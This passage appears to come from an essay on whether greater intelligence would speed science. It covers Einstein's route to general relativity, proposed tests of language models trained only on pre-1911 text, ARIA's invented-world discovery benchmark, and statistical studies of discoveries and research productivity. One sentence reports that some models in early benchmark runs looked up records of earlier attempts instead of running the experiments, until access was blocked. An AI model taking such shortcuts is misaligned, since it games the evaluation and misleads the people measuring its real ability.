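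The mistake may have delayed Einstein less than it seems. In Norton's account, Einstein returned in 1915 to mathematics he had wrongly rejected, but the historians Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn argue that he found the final equations mainly by correcting the physics of the 1913 theory, which would make his work on that theory useful. He certainly reused some of it. He calculated Mercury's orbit within days in November 1915 because he and his friend Michele Besso had worked out a method in 1913, though the theory they applied it to then gave only 18 arcseconds.

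Reasoning also left physicists with more than one plausible theory. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a simpler theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and with the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. It implied that gravity doesn't bend starlight and that Mercury's orbit should shift by about 7 arcseconds per century in the wrong direction. Physicists could reject it because astronomers had tracked Mercury carefully. An equally able physicist in 1800 would have lacked both that evidence and the theory of electromagnetism that led to special relativity.

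Confirming general relativity took longer than some of the theoretical work. Eight years passed between Einstein's first calculation of the bending of starlight and a successful measurement. German astronomers travelled to Russia to photograph an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War broke out while they were there. Greater intelligence would not have prevented the war or changed the dates of the eclipses.

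### A model with no knowledge after 1911

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing for artificial general intelligence by training a language model on human knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a summary of a report in *Nature*, describes the proposal and the first attempts.

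The choice of year matters a lot because Einstein published his ideas as he developed them. A complete library from the end of 1911 would include the equivalence principle and his first calculation of how gravity bends light.

| Texts up to | Already published | Left to discover |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1905 | Theory of electromagnetism, Riemann's geometry, Mercury's discrepancy | Special relativity and everything after it |
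| Mid-1907 | Special relativity | Equivalence principle, curved space and time, final equations |
| End of 1911 | Equivalence principle | Curved space and time, final equations |
| End of 1913 | Einstein and Grossmann's theory of curved space and time | Final equations |

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, tried a harder task with Machina Mirabilis, a model he trained on texts from before 1900. He hoped it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. His prompts described phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment with the accelerating box. One answer described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea of light quanta. Such answers were rare, and according to 张, the model mostly imitated the wording of old physics texts without understanding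 how the phenomena were related.

Two larger historical models have appeared since, but neither has produced general relativity. Talkie-1930 was trained on texts up to the end of 1930, so its training data already includes general relativity. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) suggests testing such models on later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. TypewriterLM has a more suitable cutoff of 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) mentions Hassabis's test as a possible use for such models, but its experiments measure language skills, school science and knowledge of historical events.

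Those experiments also show how weak the historical models are. Luo and colleagues tested Hla's model, which they call GPT-1900, and compared the other historical models with Qwen3-4B, a small modern model. The multiple-choice questions come from ARC, a school science test unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles.

| Model | Parameters | Easy science questions | Hard science questions | Events before the cutoff recalled |
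|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | – |

Most of the questions have four possible answers, so GPT-1900 did no better than guessing on the hard ones. Modern English may be part of its difficulty. Its score on a different test rose from 32% to 36% when Luo and colleagues rewrote the test in the prose of the 1800s. But a model that can barely answer school science questions had almost no chance of finding general relativity, even if stronger models could. If it was 99% likely to fail assuming strong models can succeed, and 100% likely to fail assuming none can, its failure changes the odds between those two views by only about 1%.

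### Too little text and too much hindsight

Not much old text survives in usable form. TypewriterLM's developers collected 54 billion tokens, or word fragments, whereas Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, nearly 280 times as many. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could gather well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the best models of 2026.

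Poor transcriptions of scanned texts make the shortage worse. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts into the text.

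The collections are also poorly suited to relativity in particular. Both are mostly or entirely in English, while Einstein published in German and the standard account of the geometry he needed was in French. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's texts, although its library books include some science.

Later knowledge also leaks in. Talkie-1930's answers mention the United Nations and the division of Germany, and TypewriterLM's mention the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced their leaks to journals that libraries had catalogued by the year of the first issue, so later volumes passed the date filter. By their strictest measure, TypewriterLM could recall at most 0.1% of events after its cutoff, but this is limited reassurance because it could recall only 6.2% of events before the cutoff. A few sentences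 about Einstein would be enough to spoil the test, and if one token in a million came from a later text, the collection would contain about 54,000 such tokens, roughly the length of a short book.

Developers can introduce more hindsight when they teach a model to answer questions. Hla used answers that modern models wrote freely, and a modern model judged Talkie's responses. Luo and colleagues instead limited TypewriterLM's example answers to words from the old documents, plus a short list of common words such as "the".

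Prompts can also give away part of the discovery. Suppose physicists in 1900 had 1,000 puzzling results to explain. Someone who picks the three most relevant ones for a model has already chosen one of about 166 million possible sets. Hla's accelerating box gave away even more, because it was the thought experiment that led Einstein to curved space and time. Hindsight also affects how people read the answers. A phrase about pulses of light stands out to someone who knows about light quanta, but a physicist in 1900 would have had to recognise its value among many wrong answers.

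The test can't use the strongest models because they have already learned general relativity, and the models that haven't are too weak. Developers might narrow this gap by training a historical model extensively on mathematics problems, since algebra reveals little about what happened after 1911.

### Can a language model invent an axiom?

Zahavy argues that the obstacle is deeper than a lack of old text. He distinguishes three kinds of reasoning: deduction applies known rules, induction generalises from many examples, and abduction invents an explanation for something surprising. He thinks a modern language model could derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might even catch the mistake of 1912–13, but could not have come up with the equivalence principle. Einstein had too few anomalies to reach that principle by induction, and he could not have deduced it because it is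 an axiom. Newton's theory was so accurate that a program trained to reduce prediction errors would have gained little by replacing it. It might instead have added a planet like Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit.

Zahavy argues that Einstein succeeded by simulating the physical sensation of falling, which a system trained on text has never had. He proposes connecting AI to "world models", simulated environments where it could act, for example by cutting the cable of a lift and observing the result.

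Einstein had more to work from than Zahavy allows. He told a friend in December 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's orbit, so he knew of an error in Newton's predictions from the beginning. He also knew that Newton's theory conflicted with special relativity, and Zahavy accepts that an AI could find such inconsistencies. The importance of sensation is also doubtful, because the weightlessness of a falling man follows from the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which textbooks described in words. The bold step was to extend the idea from falling objects to light, and a language model can at least propose generalisations of that sort. It is less clear whether the model would recognise this one as worth years of work.

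*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) describes two other replies. Zheng-Xin points out that the physicist Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations by a mostly deductive route, starting from special relativity and quantum theory and treating gravity as the effect of a particle. This shows that the equations can be reached without imagining a fall, but Feynman already knew them, and much of the theory he used didn't exist in 1911. Farmer suggests that some discoveries consist of recognising that two things are the same, as with inertial and gravitational mass, and that this doesn't require having a body.

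Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as their own counterexample. In 1900 Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in fixed units, an idea that required no imagined sensation. They say he was responding to classical physics' prediction of infinite radiation and had no data pointing to energy units. But Planck was working with a different formula, which made no such prediction, and in October 1900 he learned that new measurements in Berlin contradicted it. He found a formula that fitted the measurements and introduced the units to derive it. His example still counts against Zahavy's emphasis on the body, but it also supports the sceptics' view that the pace of progress depends on new measurements.

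They conclude that language models instead lack physical consequences for being wrong, which would force them to abandon a failing rule. But a wrong theory of radiation would not have physically harmed Planck either. If disappointment or professional pride can make a scientist change course, a developer could presumably reward a program for abandoning a failing rule.

A 2025 experiment by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, which Zahavy cites, is better evidence for his view. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits but, Zahavy reports, produced a different and incorrect law of gravity for each system. Accurate prediction evidently doesn't guarantee that a model has found the underlying law. But the researchers trained this model on orbits rather than physics books, so its failure is weaker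 evidence about a model that has already learned the idea of a universal law.

In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) divide discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They list AI examples of new solutions and equations but put only a question mark under frameworks. They place general relativity in that last category, although the mathematical framework Einstein used was already half a century old. They think AI systems still need to learn which questions to ask and how to develop a risky idea long enough to test it.

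The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might* reports that Zahavy concedes language models can choose the best of several known explanations. He denies only that they can invent a cause that nobody has put into words. This concession makes his position harder to test, because after any success a critic could search the training texts for something similar and say that the model had merely recombined it. The critic could make the same objection to Einstein by tracing the falling man's weightlessness to Newton.

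Even if Zahavy is right, he has shown a weakness in language models rather than a limit on the value of intelligence. His argument depends on the claim that Einstein needed hardly any new data, and he calls the leap to new axioms "the critical bottleneck". His argument therefore supports the view that better thinking would speed up physics, although it implies that today's language models won't provide that thinking.

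### Worlds with invented laws

Researchers can avoid relying on old texts by inventing laws of nature that aren't in any model's training data. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research, built five virtual worlds with such laws, described in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026). Each world has three to six instruments and about five hidden rules that differ completely from Earth's. ARIA's system, Albert, uses a language model to propose hypotheses, choose one to test, run the experiment and start again. It has up to 24 hours to submit a theory.

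| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All rules but one | All rules |
| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology | 3 of 5 at most | 3 of 5 at most |
| Genetics | 3 of 5 at most | 3 of 5 at most |
| Physics | 3 of 5 at most | 3 of 5 at most |

If every world had exactly five rules, GPT-5.5 found at most 18 of the 25 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at most 16. Every model missed some of the same rules. But these results date from June 2026, and scores had risen considerably over the previous six months.

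The scoring was generous in some ways and strict in others. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best result. A model with a 30% chance of finding every rule in a single run would have a 66% chance of doing so at least once in three runs. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) explains that a partly correct rule earned no credit, but a false one carried no penalty. A theory with three true rules and two false ones therefore scored the same as one with only the three true rules. In a real laboratory, someone would have to spend time and money disproving the false ones.

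The experiments come unusually close to measuring the marginal return to intelligence. ARIA kept the instruments, instructions and time limit the same and changed only the model, and newer models found more of the rules. The models also differ in speed and stored knowledge, so better reasoning may not explain the whole improvement. Because virtual experiments are quick and cheap, choosing and interpreting them were almost bound to be the main limits. The results can't show how often that is true in a real laboratory.

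In a related test in ARIA, Albert had to combine 40 imaginary compounds into the best possible material, and its score fell with each experiment it ran. ARIA found surprisingly little automatic benefit from letting the models write their own programs or save notes on strategy between attempts. Programs sometimes helped, but they also led to long debugging sessions.

Hindsight is also a problem in invented worlds. In early runs, some models looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments, until ARIA blocked access to those records. ARIA also worries that worlds built with the help of language models may be unusually easy for language models to understand. And a person can only hide rules that someone has already thought of, whereas Einstein had to find a kind of law nobody had imagined.

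### What a clean result would show

A convincing success on Hassabis's test would require a strong model with no knowledge from after 1911, given only a general question such as how to reconcile gravity with special relativity. If the model produced the final equations, that would show that physicists already had enough information by 1911 and that better thinking could have saved up to four years. It would not establish that physicists today have enough information to solve their own problems, and particle physicists may well not.

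If one copy of the model in a million found the equations while the rest proposed other theories, much of the success would come from the number of attempts rather than raw intelligence. Researchers could still easily identify the best theory by calculating what each one predicts for Mercury's orbit. Few fields have an old, precise measurement that could be used this way.

A failure would be harder to interpret, but researchers could narrow down the cause by giving the model hints one at a time. If the model derived the equations once it had the equivalence principle, but never proposed the principle itself, Zahavy's explanation would be much more plausible. If it failed even with everything Einstein knew in 1913, the cause would probably be a lack of mathematical ability. And if it also failed to repeat discoveries that many people made independently, the problem would probably be its training.

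Relativity is also unrepresentative, because people chose it for how much Einstein achieved by thought. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a committee of experts choose a breakthrough the AI system hasn't seen and supply all the knowledge that preceded it. If committees drew many breakthroughs at random from all of science, the share that a strong model could repeat without new experiments would be a minimum estimate of how often scientists already had the information they needed.

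## Statistical studies of how discoveries come about

Several researchers have compiled long lists of discoveries and looked for what came before each one, to avoid relying on famous cases like Einstein's. Economists have also used historical accidents to find out what happens when science loses people, buildings or access to foreign research.

### New tools

Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, argues that scientific progress depends mainly on new methods and instruments. In *Redefining the scientific method* (2024), he examined 761 major discoveries: all 533 that won a Nobel Prize between 1901 and 2022, and 228 others from seven books on history's greatest scientists and discoveries. For each discovery, he recorded which methods the discoverers described in their main publication.

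| What the discoverers used | Share of the 761 discoveries |
|---|---|
| Observation | 94% |
| A test of a hypothesis | 81% |
| An experiment | 75% |
| All three of these | 71% |
| Statistical methods | 62% |
| Any "sophisticated" method or instrument | 100% |

The 100% figure follows largely from Krauss's definition, because he counts mathematics as a sophisticated method. Roger Penrose's 1965 proof about black holes involved no observations, yet it counts as a discovery that depended on a method. Almost any discovery made by pure thought would also count.

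The more informative finding is that only 6% of the discoveries involved no observation, which suggests that few major discoveries come from thought alone. But the figures don't distinguish new observations from old ones, so a theorist who explained thirty-year-old measurements without waiting for an instrument is counted the same way as an astronomer who had to wait for a better telescope.

Schindler's *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (2025) records whether observation or theory came first in Nobel-winning physics discoveries. This order can be misleading, because in some cases the theory came first but had no influence on the experiment. James Bjorken, for example, had worked out the relevant theory before the experiments that won the 1990 prize, but it didn't guide the experimenters.

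According to the publisher's summary of Krauss's book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, most discoveries now follow within a few years of the tool they require. That timing would be better evidence for his view, because it would suggest that the tool was the last thing missing. In *Predictable serendipity* (2026), Krauss adds that about one in six major discoveries involved a reported moment of chance, but that other researchers with the same new tool could have made them too. X-rays, for instance, were discovered in experiments with discharge tubes, which many physicists owned.

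However, a short delay between a new tool and a discovery is weaker evidence that the tool contributed if laboratories are always getting new tools. Suppose a laboratory uses 20 methods and replaces each one every 20 years, at unrelated times. At any moment, there is about a 96% chance (1 − 0.85²⁰) that at least one is less than three years old. Nearly every discovery there would come soon after a new method, even if the method had nothing to do with it. A better test would be whether major discoveries follow new tools more closely than ordinary papers do.

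*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) found that more than 350 fields began with a new method or tool. About a quarter of these are weaker evidence than the rest because they study the tool itself, such as laser physics, which couldn't have existed before lasers.

### Inventing the tools

Even if tools limit science, intelligence could still be the bottleneck, because someone has to invent the tools. Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, examined the ten tools that contributed to the most Nobel-winning discoveries. He estimates that six, including electrophoresis and X-ray diffraction, cost less than $1,000 to develop in today's money, and the other four less than $10,000. Ernest Lawrence built his first working particle accelerator for about $25 in 1929, or $467 today. These figures seem to cover mainly materials, not salaries or the laboratories the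 inventors already had. But they suggest that the idea was the scarce input for many important tools.

PCR, a method for copying DNA, is an example. Its inventor, Kary Mullis, said it needed only a test tube, a few simple reagents and a source of heat. He thought of it in 1983, although biochemists had known about the enzyme that copies DNA since the 1950s, and Kjell Kleppe and colleagues had described a similar procedure in 1971. The delay was partly practical, because the short pieces of DNA that start the copying were hard to make until about 1980. A better thinker might have invented PCR a few years earlier, but probably not decades earlier.

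Krauss found that inventors usually started from a practical problem with a tool they were already using. Theodor Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge because he couldn't study small particles well enough with the ultramicroscope, and his student Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis because the ultracentrifuge didn't separate proteins well enough. An AI that had never worked in a laboratory might miss such problems, though it could read about them in papers from thousands of laboratories. On his web page for *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, Krauss lists a review in *Nature* whose title says that AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools. If that is right, his evidence is a reason to expect more from AI.

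Scientists already seem to be putting more effort into methods. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) used a machine-learning program to classify more than three million papers and found that the share mainly presenting a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019. The program was right over 93% of the time, so its mistakes can't easily explain such a large rise. If it misclassified 7% of papers of each kind, a true rise from 20% to 40% would appear as a rise from 24% to 41%.

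The timing of the rise in methods papers is less certain. Their share of the most cited 1% of papers rose by 0.11 percentage points a year before 1988, then by 3.42 points a year until 1991. Krauss and colleagues attribute the change to cheap computers and the growth of data. But the Web of Science, one of their two databases, has few abstracts from before 1991, so their program may have found more methods papers partly because it had more text to read. Krauss and colleagues also found that methods papers make up 30% to 50% of papers at every level of citation, including the least cited 1%, so most new methods, like most papers, have little influence.

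### Discoveries made more than once

People often make the same discovery independently, which is a more direct argument against the importance of individual intelligence. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made at roughly the same time. They concluded that an invention doesn't depend on any one inventor and becomes inevitable once its preconditions exist. Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*, which gives the list's range as 1420 to 1901, cites the two astronomers who independently predicted the planet Neptune in 1846. Both worked from the same irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

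Inventions made at "roughly the same time" can be decades apart. Ogburn and Thomas list five claimants to the steamboat, including Jouffroy, who demonstrated one in France in 1783, and Fulton, who began his successful service on the Hudson River in 1807. Even if the invention was inevitable, many people could have travelled by steamboat in those 24 years had a successful service started sooner.

As *Classics in Historiography of Science* explains, the sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples, meaning that someone else would have made them, and that those made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. He pointed to Henry Cavendish, the physicist who weighed the lead balls described earlier. Cavendish left much of his work unpublished, and others made the same discoveries without it.

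The example also shows how far ahead of others an able scientist can be. In 1781 Cavendish worked out the relationship between voltage and current now called Ohm's law, partly by judging the strength of the electric shocks he gave himself. Georg Ohm published the law 46 years later. Cavendish was rich enough to build whatever apparatus he wanted, so intelligence wasn't his only advantage.

Merton (1963) notes that people had repeatedly pointed out the frequency of multiple discoveries for a century and a half, which made the observation itself a multiple discovery. Merton still thought genius mattered. He saw a genius as someone who alone makes many discoveries that would otherwise take many scientists. The physicist Lord Kelvin, for instance, took part in at least 32 multiple discoveries. If Merton was right, greater intelligence can replace many people, which is roughly what optimists expect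 of AI.

Multiple discoveries are also less surprising than they look. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one at random. The apples are discoveries whose preconditions exist. By chance alone, some apples attract several hands and others none. The results closely match most of the 264 multiple discoveries that Merton studied in detail:

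| Number of discoverers | Price's 1,000 apples | Merton's cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | – |
| One | 368 | – |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 4 | 17 |

In Price's model, different people often make the same discovery independently, even though 37% of the available discoveries go unmade. A long list of such cases therefore doesn't show that people find everything as soon as they can. The 37% isn't an estimate for real science, because scientists don't search at random and usually stop working on a problem once someone publishes the answer. But nobody can list the available discoveries that scientists haven't made.

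### Inventions that came late

Some inventions seem to have appeared long after they became possible. For thousands of years, weavers passed the shuttle through the loom by hand. In 1733 John Kay patented a way to send it across with a cord and a wooden track, which let one weaver make wide cloth that had previously taken two. René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816 by rolling up sheets of paper and listening to a patient's chest through the tube.

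Scientists can also be slow to adopt a method. Krauss writes that doctors began using randomised controlled trials in 1948 but economists adopted them only in the early 2000s. He exaggerates the delay, because the American government began a large randomised trial of income support in 1968. Economists also needed funders for their trials, but the idea of assigning people to groups by lottery had been in print for decades and required no new instrument.

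Selection distorts both kinds of evidence. Multiple discoveries are easy to find because rivals argue over who was first. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent a few hours before Elisha Gray, and the writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, says the resulting lawsuit cost millions of dollars. If Gray had started work five years later, telephones would already have been on sale, so he would have had no reason to invent one, and nobody would count the telephone as a multiple discovery.

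People find examples of late inventions by looking for things that seem obvious now, so the examples are not a representative sample. They may also overlook a missing precondition, such as good enough thread or enough customers for wide cloth. Doctors, for example, had little reason to invent the stethoscope until they began comparing the sounds in a patient's chest with what they found after death. A historian could avoid both problems by choosing inventions at random, finding the date when the last necessary ingredient became available, and measuring the delay between that date and the invention.

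Good Science Project's *Making Our Own Luck* describes a study that looked for early signs of transformative discoveries. An average of five years before each discovery it examined, scientists had published a burst of influential papers on a new and rapidly changing topic. This is what one would expect if discoveries happen once their preconditions are in place, but it also fits the view that they come from a sudden increase in the number of people thinking about a problem.

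### Eighteen times as many researchers

If more thinking were what science needed, employing more researchers should speed it up. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that it takes more and more researchers to maintain the same rate of progress. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

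"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. For computer chips, research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, halving every ten years. It halved about every 20 years for drug discovery and about every 14 for the American economy as a whole. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers, so a rise in the cost of laboratory equipment looks the same as hiring more people. Its figures therefore can't show whether thinking or experiments became more expensive.

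The result also depends on what counts as a constant rate of progress. The 43 years from 1971 to 2014 contain about 21.5 doublings, so the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold. Each researcher achieved one eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971 if progress is measured in doublings, but about 165,000 times as much if it is measured in transistors added per chip. Economists usually prefer to count doublings because they care about percentage growth, but someone who wants to know how much more computation a chip can do might reasonably prefer to count transistors.

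In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues challenge the view that ideas are getting harder to find. They matched American firms to their patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had risen. They suggest that economic growth slowed for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas. But firms can patent more without inventing more, and even a fall in patents per researcher wouldn't show that ideas had become less useful. Their work is a better objection to the figures for the whole economy than to those for chips, where progress is easy to measure directly.

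One reason for falling productivity may be that each generation has more to learn. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones found that each decade, the age at which American inventors got their first patent rose by about 0.6 years and the size of their teams grew by about 17%. Inventors also became less likely to switch fields. In *Age and Great Invention* (2010), he found that the average age at which people made Nobel-winning discoveries and great inventions rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

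In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill, Yin, Jones and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found that the further researchers moved from their previous topics, the less impact their new work had. The effect has grown over the past five decades. This fits the burden of knowledge, though readers and reviewers may also be less willing to trust an outsider.

If Jones is right, AI could help science a great deal through stored knowledge alone. A scientist might need five years to learn the literature of a second field, but a language model has already been trained on much of it.

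### Chollet's claim that progress is linear

Chollet made a similar argument in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), long before his essay on the intelligence explosion. He argues that scientific progress is linear even though the resources for it grow exponentially. According to the figures he cites, the number of scientists doubled every 50 years between 1500 and 1900 and then grew tenfold every 50 years. But he says that physicists didn't understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940, and that they may even have made less progress in that period than in the 50 years before it.

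His explanation is that the first people in a field take the easiest important discoveries. He illustrates this with a simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random importance and a random required effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and choose the remaining discoveries with the most total importance they can reach. On average, the first researcher earns 801 points of importance, the second 310 and the third 246.

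Chollet concludes that each researcher's contribution falls exponentially, so exponential growth in resources produces only linear progress. But his figures don't fit an exponential decline, in which each number would be the same fraction of the previous one. The second is 39% of the first, and the third is 79% of the second. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, very close to the 801, 1,133 and 1,387 expected if total progress grew with the square root of total effort. The square root relationship also follows mathematically from his assumptions, as long as plenty of good discoveries remain.

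If progress grows with the square root of effort and effort doubles every 15 years, progress still grows exponentially, doubling every 30 years. In Chollet's model, progress eventually stops because there are only 100 discoveries to make, but it isn't linear before then. He gives no data on how many discoveries real fields contain.

Chollet then applies the supposed exponential decline to an AI that improves itself. Each improvement makes the AI faster at finding the next one but is less important than the last by a constant factor. As in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, the AI's progress then dies out. This conclusion depends on the exponential decline, which Chollet's simulation didn't produce. He also accepts that progress could be exponential at first if enough big discoveries were available, and that new fields open up new discoveries. But he assumes that finding new fields gets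 harder in the same way.

His examples are also selective. He wrote that computers had become a million times faster since 1960 while the collection of known algorithms was only a few times better. But the mathematician Martin Grötschel found that between 1988 and 2003, better algorithms made solving one planning problem about 43,000 times faster, while faster processors made it about 1,000 times faster. That is an extreme case, and many older algorithms have hardly improved.

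Chollet later added a note saying that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen supports his hypothesis with data. Collison and Nielsen asked leading scientists to compare randomly chosen pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and say which was more important. Physicists tended to prefer discoveries from the early twentieth century, while the results for chemistry and medicine showed a slight improvement over time.

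The survey is good evidence that the typical prize-winning discovery hasn't become dramatically more important. But it doesn't measure the number of important discoveries, because the Nobel committees give only one prize a year in each field, however many discoveries deserve one. Counting papers wouldn't solve this. As Clancy's *Science is getting harder* points out, scientists have to publish something, so if they make fewer big discoveries they may write more papers about small ones.

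### Bad institutions or hard problems?

In his 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky blamed institutions for the disappointing returns. More money and more scientists don't produce much more science if universities, funders and journals use them badly. There is some evidence that funding rules matter. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists on ordinary government grants with similar biologists whose funder, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, gave them several years of freedom and tolerated early failures. The Hughes-funded biologists produced nearly twice as many papers among the most cited 1%. However, the institute chooses people it expects to succeed, and the comparison may not have fully removed that advantage.

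Institutions are a less convincing explanation for the decline in research productivity in computer chips. Chip companies competed fiercely and earned enormous profits from better chips, yet their research productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole. They may have duplicated each other's work, but they probably didn't become 18 times as wasteful. Much of the decline was probably because the problems became harder.

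None of this measures what greater intelligence would do, because employing more researchers is different from employing better ones. If researchers' ability follows a bell curve, the best of 18,000 will be only about 0.75 standard deviations better than the best of 1,000, or 11 points on a scale like IQ. Adding researchers might help a lot if no discovery required more ability than the existing ones had, but adding them at this rate would almost never produce someone three standard deviations better than the best of them, if the next step required that.

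Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the average ability of researchers fell as research expanded, because the most talented people tend to become researchers first. If so, part of the decline in research productivity comes from this fall in ability rather than from harder problems, which would make intelligence look more valuable.

Comparing scientists with one another is a better test of whether intelligence limits scientific progress. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed Americans who had scored in the top 1% on mathematical ability at age 13. Even among people with the same kind of degree, those with higher scores later published more scientific papers and earned more patents. So ability still seems to matter near the top of the human range. But if Merton was right about multiples, some of the most able people's success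 comes from making discoveries that others would soon have made. Their advantage as individuals could then be much larger than their effect on the speed of science.

### Losing scientists, buildings and journals

Natural experiments can separate some of these causes. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), the economist Fabian Waldinger compared the effects of two disasters on university departments of physics, chemistry and mathematics in Germany and Austria. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists, around 15% of the total. Allied bombing later destroyed many of the buildings. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and bomb damage also varied widely, mostly for reasons unrelated to the quality of the departments' research.

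Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, while losing 10% of its buildings to bombing reduced it by only about 0.05. The effect of the bombing on output soon disappeared, but departments that had lost scientists were still behind in 1980. Losing the best scientists did the most harm.

People were therefore much harder to replace than buildings. But a building isn't the same as an instrument or an experiment. Mathematicians can work almost anywhere, and chemists can share a laboratory for a few years. Waldinger's comparison also can't separate the dismissed scientists' raw intelligence from their knowledge, including years of training and practical skill. It is evidence that physical resources were not the only limit, but weaker evidence about intelligence itself.

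Two related studies help to explain the damage. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics did much worse after their departments lost good professors. A one-standard-deviation fall in department quality reduced a student's chance of eventually becoming a full professor by about ten percentage points. But in *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), he found no sign that the scientists who remained became less productive after losing their colleagues. The dismissed scientists seem to have mattered for their own work and teaching rather than for any effect on their colleagues' research.

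Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention*, found that American patents rose by about 31% in the fields of chemistry where the German Jewish refugees worked. Much of the increase came from American inventors who entered those fields. So adding talented people can speed up invention, just as losing them can slow it down, though the refugees also brought German knowledge that Americans lacked.

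*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) tests whether scientists produce less when they lose access to foreign research. The First World War cut scientists off from journals published by the other side, and a boycott of German and Austrian scientists continued into the 1920s. The paper compares scientists whose fields had relied heavily on foreign research with scientists in the same country who relied more on research from home. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in leading journals and did less work that earned Nobel nominations. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most cited 1% of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3%.

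The most able scientists suffered the largest absolute losses. This suggests that ability and knowledge are complements, meaning that each makes the other more valuable. It supports the sceptics' view that brilliant people can't do much without access to what others have learned. It also means that intelligence is more valuable when knowledge is easy to get, as it is for a language model.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) found that losing a leading scientist can help a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, they studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while active, and compared their fields with similar fields whose stars survived. After a death, the star's former collaborators published about 20% fewer papers in the field. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

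The newcomers often drew on different earlier research, and seem to have been reluctant to challenge the star's approach while the star was alive. So the fields had enough able people but were not open enough to new approaches, which fits Yudkowsky's criticism of institutions. But a star's death removes influence as well as intelligence, and other capable scientists were available to take over. This evidence doesn't show what would have happened if a field had gained someone far more able than its existing members.

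## What AI has done in mathematics and theory

In 2026 AI systems solved several problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so the field gained something like the exceptionally able newcomer missing from those statistics.

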